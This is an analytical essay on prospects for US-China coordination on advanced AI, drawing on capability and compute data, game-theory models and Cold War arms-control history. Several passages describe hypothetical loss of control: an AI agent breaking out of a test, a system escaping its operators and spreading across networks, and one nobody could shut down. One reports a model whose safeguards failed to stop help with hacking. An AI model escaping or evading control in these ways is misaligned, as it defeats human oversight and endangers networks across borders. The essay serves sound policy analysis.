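# The United States, China and the prospects for international coordination on advanced AI

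## What has to be coordinated, and why the United States and China matter most

International coordination on advanced AI is the effort by governments to agree on how companies and armed forces develop, test and use the most capable general-purpose AI systems. "Advanced AI" (or "frontier AI") covers today's leading systems and their successors. As of late 2026, companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the current ones. The two governments are also rivals. The United States restricts AI chip sales to China, both governments treat AI as a source of military and economic strength, and their few commitments to each other on AI do not limit what either side may build.

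### Which problems cross borders

Governments can make much of their AI policy without foreign partners. A government can set its own rules for hiring software, police use of facial recognition or the privacy of chatbot users, because its courts have jurisdiction over the firms and the people they affect. These rules vary widely between countries. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts the European Union, which prohibits social scoring, with China, where the state widely uses facial recognition. The European ban protects Europeans regardless of what the Chinese government decides.

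Other dangers are beyond any one country's control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, lists four that worry governments of very different kinds: cyberattacks on infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems that act in ways their operators cannot predict or control. Experts disagree most about the last.

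Such dangers can reach other countries by accident. An AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) may break out of a test in one country and damage computers in another, whose government had no say in the test. Misuse crosses borders even more easily when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. A system that escaped its operators' control and spread across networks would be a problem for every state with computers on those networks. Military escalation involves a foreign power by definition, for instance when one side mistakes an automated intrusion into its command network for the start of an attack.

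Competitive pressure on safety is a cause of harm more than a harm in itself. A company that spends three months on testing loses that time to a foreign rival that skips the tests, and its government may hesitate to require testing for the same reason. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, observes that people often object to calls to slow down AI development by saying the race would then be lost. No domestic law removes this pressure, because it comes from abroad.

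### Four levels of coordination

The least demanding response is an *exchange of information*, in which governments tell each other about dangers, test results or accidents without accepting limits on their own conduct. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this when they jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They found that it helped with offensive hacking and that its safeguards did not stop it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Britain and the United States are allies, but the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is meant to let rivals report serious accidents to each other.

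*Parallel restraint* goes further. Each government limits its own developers under its own rules and promises the other nothing. The clearest AI example is testing before release. According to GCSP's commentary, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a new frontier model before release. Chinese technical standards also point towards testing before release, with a special tier for systems whose training takes around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Because neither measure depends on the other, each government can easily adopt its own and can drop it at any time.

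In *mutual commitments*, each side makes a promise to the other. In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a signed agreement as Werbach describes it, and it gave neither side any means of checking the other's systems.

The hardest level is a *verified regime with third parties*, in which outside inspectors check compliance and other states take part. No such regime exists for AI. A plausible version would start with an international threshold suggested by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank whose report the GCSP commentary discusses. Models above roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations would get special scrutiny. States would also cap training runs above that line and let an international inspectorate into their data centres. Chatham House judges this out of reach for now because,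 in its view, China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home.

### The two leading states in figures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Those data end in December 2025, but a later Epoch comparison puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware reported that comparison in November 2026, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

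AISI measured only hacking ability. In mid-2026 it gave two Chinese models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

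This estimate covers only cyber skills, and it compares models with public weights against models with private ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with America. AISI made no special effort to draw out the Chinese models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. On the other hand, two American models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat it. In a later joint evaluation, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, which is a reason for caution about expecting open models to make the same jump.

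Estimates also vary with the test and the tester. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI, a US government body, may have a political agenda, and that an independent index showed a steady gap. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 3 percent, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. A month later the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65, a shortfall of 28 percent. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on that index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*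 (2026).

The most defensible estimate is that Chinese developers trail American ones by roughly half a year. This matters a good deal for coordination because Chinese developers could match American capabilities within a year or so if the United States alone stopped, while a halt by China alone would leave the most advanced systems still improving.

The gap in compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, then about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data. China received 18 percent of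 the chips by number, but they were weaker. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026.

These figures understate how much compute Chinese companies can use. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's total compute, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese firms also rent chips in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, when Washington issued a rule to restrict the practice. Whether the Commerce Department will enforce that rule is uncertain.

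The American lead in AI is small relative to the American advantage in compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training but leads by only about six and a half months, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews. The institute attributes much of this mismatch to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing rejects the American charge that Chinese companies do this aggressively and maliciously.

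### What other countries control

Neither the United States nor China makes advanced AI alone. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korean firms. Epoch estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. The European Union can set conditions for access to its large market, though Chatham House finds that few other governments have followed its AI rules.

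China also has leverage over the supply chain. It mines roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earths and processes 90 percent, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. In 2025 Washington again allowed sales of one Nvidia chip to China as part of a deal in which Beijing eased its rare-earth restrictions. Such leverage can delay a rival or extract a concession, but it does not give Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea a say over how American and Chinese companies test their models.

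### Two ways to describe the race

Any serious limit on advanced AI therefore needs both the United States and China. Whether they would keep to one depends on what each expects to gain. Two simple games illustrate the possibilities. In both, each state either restrains itself, for example by holding back a dangerous model until it passes certain tests, or races ahead. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

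In a *prisoner's dilemma* each side would most like to race while the other holds back:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. Racing is better in either case, and the same holds for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 3. Trust does not help, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. Restraint can become the better choice only if the payoffs change, for example through a penalty for cheating or the prospect of losing future cooperation.

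In an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the best choice depends on what the other side will do. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining itself. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. Two states that both want restraint can therefore still race if each thinks the other is more likely than not to cheat.

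The threshold of one half depends on these numbers. If inspectors would catch cheating early, a side that showed restraint alone would lose less. If its payoff rose from 1 to 1.5, the required probability would drop to one third. Verification can therefore make each side more confident in the other's restraint and also reduce the harm to a side whose confidence proves wrong.

Analysts disagree about which game the two states are playing, and the answer probably differs from one danger to the next. Chatham House describes a contest for a strategic advantage that no rival could match, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Werbach finds that Chinese policy treats AI more as a means to growth than as a race with a finish line, which leaves more room for assurance. Neither government gains if terrorists build a pathogen or an AI system escapes control, but each benefits from finding secret flaws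 in the other's software, and Werbach doubts that either will give up that ability. Formal models of an AI race also account for differences in speed, risk and information.

### What a decline of leadership could mean

A decline of leadership may mean that the leading states hold a smaller share of the relevant power. In AI, the evidence for such a decline would be frontier models from other countries, or a growing share of compute outside the United States and China. The data for 2026 suggest the opposite. The American share of new compute is rising, and in a chart that Poleg built from Epoch's database, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models.

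They may also mean that the United States and China are less willing to lead. Signs of this include withdrawals from treaties, unpaid contributions and a refusal to accept burdens that others would then share. By these signs, the United States has clearly become less willing. Chatham House lists its withdrawals from climate accords, human rights bodies and the World Health Organization, along with cuts in foreign aid. China has moved in the opposite direction, at least on paper. Its action plan of July 2025 calls for a global system of AI governance through the United Nations. But a plan is easy to publish, and money or binding limits on Chinese developers would be much stronger evidence of willingness.

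Finally, two powerful and willing states may be unable to act together, which requires them to reach agreements and keep them while they quarrel about other things. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation, and later that month the two governments agreed on the incident channel. The American rule on rented chips followed in November, creating a serious dispute within two months of that agreement.

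## Nuclear and biological arms agreements between rivals, 1946–2026

Washington and Moscow regulated nuclear weapons together during the Cold War, even as they competed for decades over warheads and over sales of reactors to developing countries. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) points out that they signed arms control agreements, supported a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons and set up hotlines. But their first attempt at an agreement collapsed, Moscow secretly broke one treaty on a huge scale, and by 2026 no binding limits remained on the size of their nuclear arsenals.

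### From the Baruch Plan to the hotline

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority for nuclear energy. It would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

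Moscow objected above all to the order of these steps. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors, who would have seen its own bomb project, while the United States kept its weapons until a later stage. Moscow also objected to losing the veto, because Washington could count on a majority at the UN. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss control. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have refused any plan that left his country permanently without the bomb.

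The next serious efforts followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated through messages that could take half a day to encode, transmit, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. The hotline carried text, which gave each side time to translate and think. The agreement did not limit weapons or require inspectors. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why he was sending aircraft towards a damaged American ship.

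In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans had reduced their demand to seven a year, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The treaty covered roughly the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

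### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers

Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by the end of 1964, and both superpowers expected more countries to follow. In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty to prevent this. The main obstacle was a NATO plan for a jointly run nuclear fleet, which would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that permitted the fleet. After the United States abandoned the plan, the negotiators agreed that nuclear states would not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. American bombs could still stay in allied countries under American control.

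On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave the disarmament committee in Geneva separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They left Article III, which covered inspection, blank because they had not settled whether Western Europe's own nuclear agency could inspect its members or whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to do it. In January 1968 they agreed on wording that let the IAEA make arrangements with groups of states. Other governments won a firmer right to civilian nuclear technology, regular review conferences and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. They could not change the basic division between the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by the start of 1967, which could keep their weapons, and all other members, which had to renounce them and accept inspection.

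India stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and in May 1974 exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States then brought the main nuclear exporters together in London, including the Soviet Union and France, although France had not signed the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew from seven members to 15 and published common rules in 1978. Members agreed to sell listed goods only to buyers that accepted inspections, and to show restraint in exporting plants that could make bomb material. The rules also protected each exporter from losing orders to a less careful competitor.

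### Collusion or common interest?

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe superpower cooperation on nonproliferation as collusion. Their account combines a cartel, in which the superpowers force other states to stay non-nuclear, with a grand bargain, in which those states comply voluntarily because they get something in return. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither works alone, because some states will give up the bomb only under pressure, but the superpowers can sustain that pressure only if most states comply without it. Cooperation also protects each superpower from the risk of disciplining its own allies while its rival arms others. Their evidence comes from the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a data set of superpower reactions to states that refused to join or comply.

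Many non-nuclear states also wanted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, because a country that gives up the bomb is much safer if its neighbours do too. Ireland campaigned for one from 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously backed its proposal in 1961. Latin American governments signed a treaty for a nuclear-free zone in February 1967, six months before the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the non-proliferation treaty.

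Even West Germany, a main target of the treaty, saw some advantage in inspection. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites American records from 1967 in which West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But the same officials recognised that inspections would show Moscow they were not secretly building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack.

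The objection would defeat a pure cartel theory, but Coe and Vaynman expect most members to join willingly. Voluntary restraint may also have depended on enforcement. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Hal Brands argues that states were more willing to forgo the bomb if they expected the great powers to stop their rivals from getting it. In the terms of an assurance game, the two leading powers made each smaller state more confident that the others would show restraint.

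The superpowers' reasons for colluding are less certain. Coe and Vaynman stress the trouble that France's bomb caused in NATO and China's caused in the communist bloc. In the same forum, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to strategic parity, which pushed both sides to stabilise Europe. He also doubts that either superpower put non-proliferation first when it clashed with Cold War strategy. US policy towards Pakistan supports his doubt. Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, admitted that Washington still objected to the Pakistani nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for the time being.

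More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. This is only partly due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because American alliances also made a bomb less necessary for countries such as West Germany and Japan. But the treaty probably could not have spread so widely if either superpower had been helping its allies evade it.

### One treaty without inspectors and one with them

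The superpowers again submitted identical drafts in 1971, this time for a ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile use. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

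The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

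Inspectors would have struggled to detect biological weapons, because the agents are microscopic and the equipment that grows them also makes vaccines. Vaynman and Volpe assess such problems by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Biotechnology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would need deep access to detect a weapon. Because the technology is also widely used, that access would expose much else. Nuclear technology is hard to classify too, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it serves few purposes and is separate from other industry, so inspectors in a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

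The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 shows how negotiators can make intrusive inspection acceptable. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total. Satellites could count fixed silos, but many of these missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they did not want Soviet inspectors near their own stealth and radar technology.

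In the second round, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor for its exit. The sensor could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Some cheating remained possible, but both sides judged they would detect enough of it.

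### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) develops a general theory from this experience. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power at lower cost. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other would cheat secretly. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting its rival monitor it, so being monitored must itself carry some danger.

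In their model, state A monitors and state B may arm. They divide a disputed good worth 1 in each period, and δ is the weight that they give to the next period compared with the present one. If B tries to arm, it pays a cost *k* and succeeds with probability λ. A always notices a success, and notices a failed attempt with probability τ. B will keep its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *V*) − *k*

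Here *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, which A can offer B as a reward. *N* is B's position with the new weapons, and *V* is its position if A punishes it. The left side is the reward multiplied by B's chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Better detection raises the left side, while faster or more decisive weapons raise the right side.

A must also keep its promise. Inspectors may discover where B is weak, which makes a war or an arms race more attractive to A. Let *W*(τ) be A's expected value from conflict when B is open to inspection. The deal survives only if

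1 + δ*W*(τ) − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value available to both states. The left side adds up what each could get by breaking the deal, A by exploiting what it has learned and B by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the left side is larger, no division of the good can satisfy both states.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the two limits. Suppose that δ is 0.9, so the total is 10, and that conflict would leave A with 6 and B with 3. New weapons would raise the value of conflict to B from 3 to 7, and an attempt to get them would reduce B's payoff by 0.1 and succeed one time in five. A then needs at least a 61 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapons would raise B's value only to 6.5, 49 percent is enough. But if inspections raise the value of conflict to A from 6 to more than about 6.3, the deal fails however well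 they detect cheating. Verification can therefore destroy an agreement as well as support it, whereas in the simple assurance game it could only help.

Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept blocking inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters, so Saddam had reason to fear inspections even with no weapons to hide. The United States took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman claim that the war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime, but their claim gives little weight to other American motives for removing Saddam.

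Researchers disagree about one of the model's Cold War tests. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks produced limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. In a later study, Vaynman and Volpe find that satellites had little to do with it, because military missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. By then the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still left from large, well-known launch sites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better monitoring tools will not always make a deal possible when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike.

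### How the system decayed

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019. It left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. In 2023 Russia quit the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe.

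Violations hurt trust more than they changed the military balance. Wolfsthal (2020) argues that American verification and timely responses helped keep Russia from gaining a clear advantage through its breaches. The earlier Soviet biological weapons programme was a far larger breach, and there were no inspectors to expose it.

That left New START, signed in Prague in April 2010 (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*). It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine and finds that Russia still honoured the limits. The United States was less certain without inspections, and its compliance report for 2024,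 quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, concluded that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

In September 2025 Moscow offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called instead for a "modernized" treaty. His administration wanted China included, but Beijing refused, arguing that its arsenal was on a different scale. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* cites an estimate of at least 600 Chinese warheads, with about 100 added each year since 2023. Moscow wants British and French weapons counted, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Six months after the treaty expired, a source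 told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject.

Russia and the United States still own most of the world's nuclear warheads, though China's growing arsenal has reduced their share. They mainly lost the ability to act together, and then the willingness to keep limits that did not bind China. Hostility alone does not explain this well, since they had signed agreements before when relations were bad. An analysis in War on the Rocks also finds that arms control is possible when geopolitics are tense.

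The hotline, the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention all remain in place, although the biological convention, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has no inspections. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect the American side of the non-proliferation system to weaken, because Washington will have to offer more in deals with states that want nuclear weapons and will find those deals harder to uphold. According to Blinova (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, a formula that Reagan and Gorbachev used in 1985. Even on Sputnik's account, these statements fall well short of a limit on weapons.

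### What carries over to AI

The hotline is the easiest precedent to copy, because it helps both sides and exposes almost nothing. Werbach sees the safety of frontier AI as today's counterpart to the accidental nuclear war that both superpowers feared. The suppliers' group is another relevant precedent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods on its list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He proposes letting only countries whose AI rules are inspected import the best chips.

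A joint effort to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, such as the one Washington announced in May 2026, would resemble the superpowers' collusion against nuclear proliferation. But the Soviet Union had little to gain from handing out bomb designs, whereas Chinese companies win users around the world by publishing their models' weights. To join such an effort, the Chinese government would have to restrain one of its industry's main strengths. China might also see a cap on compute as another Baruch Plan, since it would accept limits while the United States kept its much larger stock of chips.

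Inspectors could count missiles and watch factories, but a model's weights can be copied in secret. Belfield proposes counting chips and monitoring large data centres instead, and later designs for AI verification build on this approach. He acknowledges that it works only if the most capable systems continue to need enormous amounts of computing power. Chips are hard to track too, as their smuggling into China shows.

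Private companies own most advanced AI systems, whereas the governments that signed the INF Treaty owned the missiles it covered. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that private ownership could make inspection easier, because civilian sites usually hold fewer military secrets. But companies guard their own secrets, and the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspection to protect its secrets during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The armed forces also use commercial AI models, so an inspector of a company's systems might learn both military and commercial secrets.

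The pace of AI development may be the hardest difference to overcome. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and the missiles it covered stayed in service much longer. Talks of that length on AI would outlast several generations of models. An agreement that took years to negotiate could still establish a procedure, such as testing before release, but a limit on named systems would soon be out of date.

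Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", where detecting a violation requires more access than states can safely give. This is truer of military software than of the largest data centres, which are at least visible. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, for example by banning certain attacks, because other states can observe the effects. But a government would then learn of a violation only after the damage, which would be too late if the violation were the release of a pathogen or of an AI system that nobody could shut down.

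## Theories of whether cooperation needs a leading power, 1965–1991

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took shape because the two strongest states wanted it and pressured the rest. In the 1970s and 1980s, an influential group of scholars argued that cooperation in the world economy also depended on power and needed one dominant state to organise it. If the same holds for advanced AI, a decline in American leadership would make agreement much less likely.

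### Public goods and the Great Depression

The economist Mancur Olson supplied the reasoning behind these theories in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He studied goods that every member of a group enjoys, whether or not that member helped to provide them. In a large group, each contribution costs the contributor something but adds almost nothing to the total, so a self-interested member will rely on others to contribute. Since everyone can reason this way, the group may get too little of the good, or none, even when the good is worth more to its members than it costs.

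Olson allowed for exceptions where one member has a large enough stake to provide the good alone, or where a few members watch one another closely enough to keep everyone contributing. Large organisations can also reward contributors with something that others do not get. For example, American farmers who joined the Farm Bureau supported lobbying that helped all farmers, but only members got its cheap insurance.

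Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped design the Marshall Plan, applied this reasoning to the 1930s in *The World in Depression* (1973). The worst phase of the Depression began with a banking crisis in Vienna in 1931. German banks held deposits there and London banks had lent to Germany, so the panic spread to Berlin and then to London and New York. Kindleberger thought that one country could have stabilised the system by keeping its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, lending abroad during slumps and providing emergency credit in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but no longer had the means, and the United States, which did, was unwilling. Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* quotes him as writing that "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Each country then protected itself, and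 all ended up worse off.

Robert Keohane's *The demand for international regimes* (1982) discussed the general version of this argument as the "theory of hegemonic stability". The theory holds that strong international rules develop more easily when one state, the hegemon, has far more power than any other. It generalised from two cases, Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth. Stone, Slantchev and London, in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (2008), report that later tests on trade gave mixed results. On war and peace, some statistical studies support a link between one dominant power and stability, but others dispute it. Stone and colleagues regard the theory as largely discredited but still think the distribution of power affects how states cooperate.

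### How many states are enough?

To see when a leader is necessary, suppose that each state can pay 10 to supply one unit of a public good, such as a programme that tests AI models for dangerous biological knowledge and gives every government the results. Every state benefits from every unit.

If each unit of a public good costs 10 and one state gains 12 from it, that state will pay for a unit alone and come out 2 ahead. The other states benefit without paying. Kindleberger had this kind of leader in mind.

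Now suppose the two largest states gain only 6 each per unit. Neither will act alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 6. But if both pay, there are two units, so each gains 12 and nets 2. If they gain only 4 each per unit, two states are not enough, because each would pay 10 to gain 8. They need a third state like themselves to pay for a third unit, so that each again gains 12 and nets 2.

A *k-group* is the smallest group that gains from supplying a good even if nobody else contributes. Here *k* is the smallest whole number for which *k* times each state's gain per unit exceeds 10. It is one when each state gains 12, two when each gains 6 and three when each gains 4.

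A k-group can still fail to act. These are the results for two states that gain 6 per unit, with the American result first:

| | China pays | China does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **US pays** | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| **US does not pay** | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

Each state would rather let the other pay for the good, because it then gets 6 instead of 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, even though the two states together are large enough to supply the good.

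One solution is to change the payoffs. A state is always 4 better off if it doesn't contribute, so a penalty of more than 4 for not contributing, or a private benefit of more than 4 for contributing, would make contributing worthwhile. Many international bodies offer such benefits; for example, only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it. But states that don't contribute can't always be excluded. Stone and colleagues point out that the United States could hardly have threatened to abandon Monaco to the Soviet Union for failing to contribute to Western defence. In AI, a government could withhold its test results from countries that do no testing, but it could not deny them the protection they get when a dangerous model stays unreleased.

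Repeated dealings offer another way out. Suppose that each state pays as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other fails to pay. Let δ be the value that a state puts on a gain in the next period compared with the same gain today. Continued cooperation is worth 2 in every period, or 2/(1 − δ) in total. A state that stops paying gets 6 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation lasts only if

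2/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, which means δ ≥ 2/3

The states must therefore value the next period's gains at least two thirds as much as today's. Permanent retaliation is a harsh threat, and carrying it out would hurt both sides. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a milder strategy called tit for tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. With these payoffs, tit for tat has the same two-thirds minimum.

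In larger groups, states must value the future more for cooperation to last. If each unit contributed gives each of three states 4, a state that lets the other two contribute gets 8 instead of 2, so δ, the value it places on the next round relative to the present one, must be at least 0.75. The result also depends on whether the states expect to keep dealing with each other. If a government saw a 40 percent chance that a breakthrough in AI would settle the contest before the next round, its δ could be no higher than 0.6, which is too low to sustain cooperation even between two states.

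Duncan Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, used simple formal models to argue against the idea that cooperation needs a single dominant state. He objected that the theory applies only where the issues at stake are public goods, and that it assumes, probably wrongly, that states cannot act collectively. He found that a dominant state's decline can even produce a better and fairer outcome.

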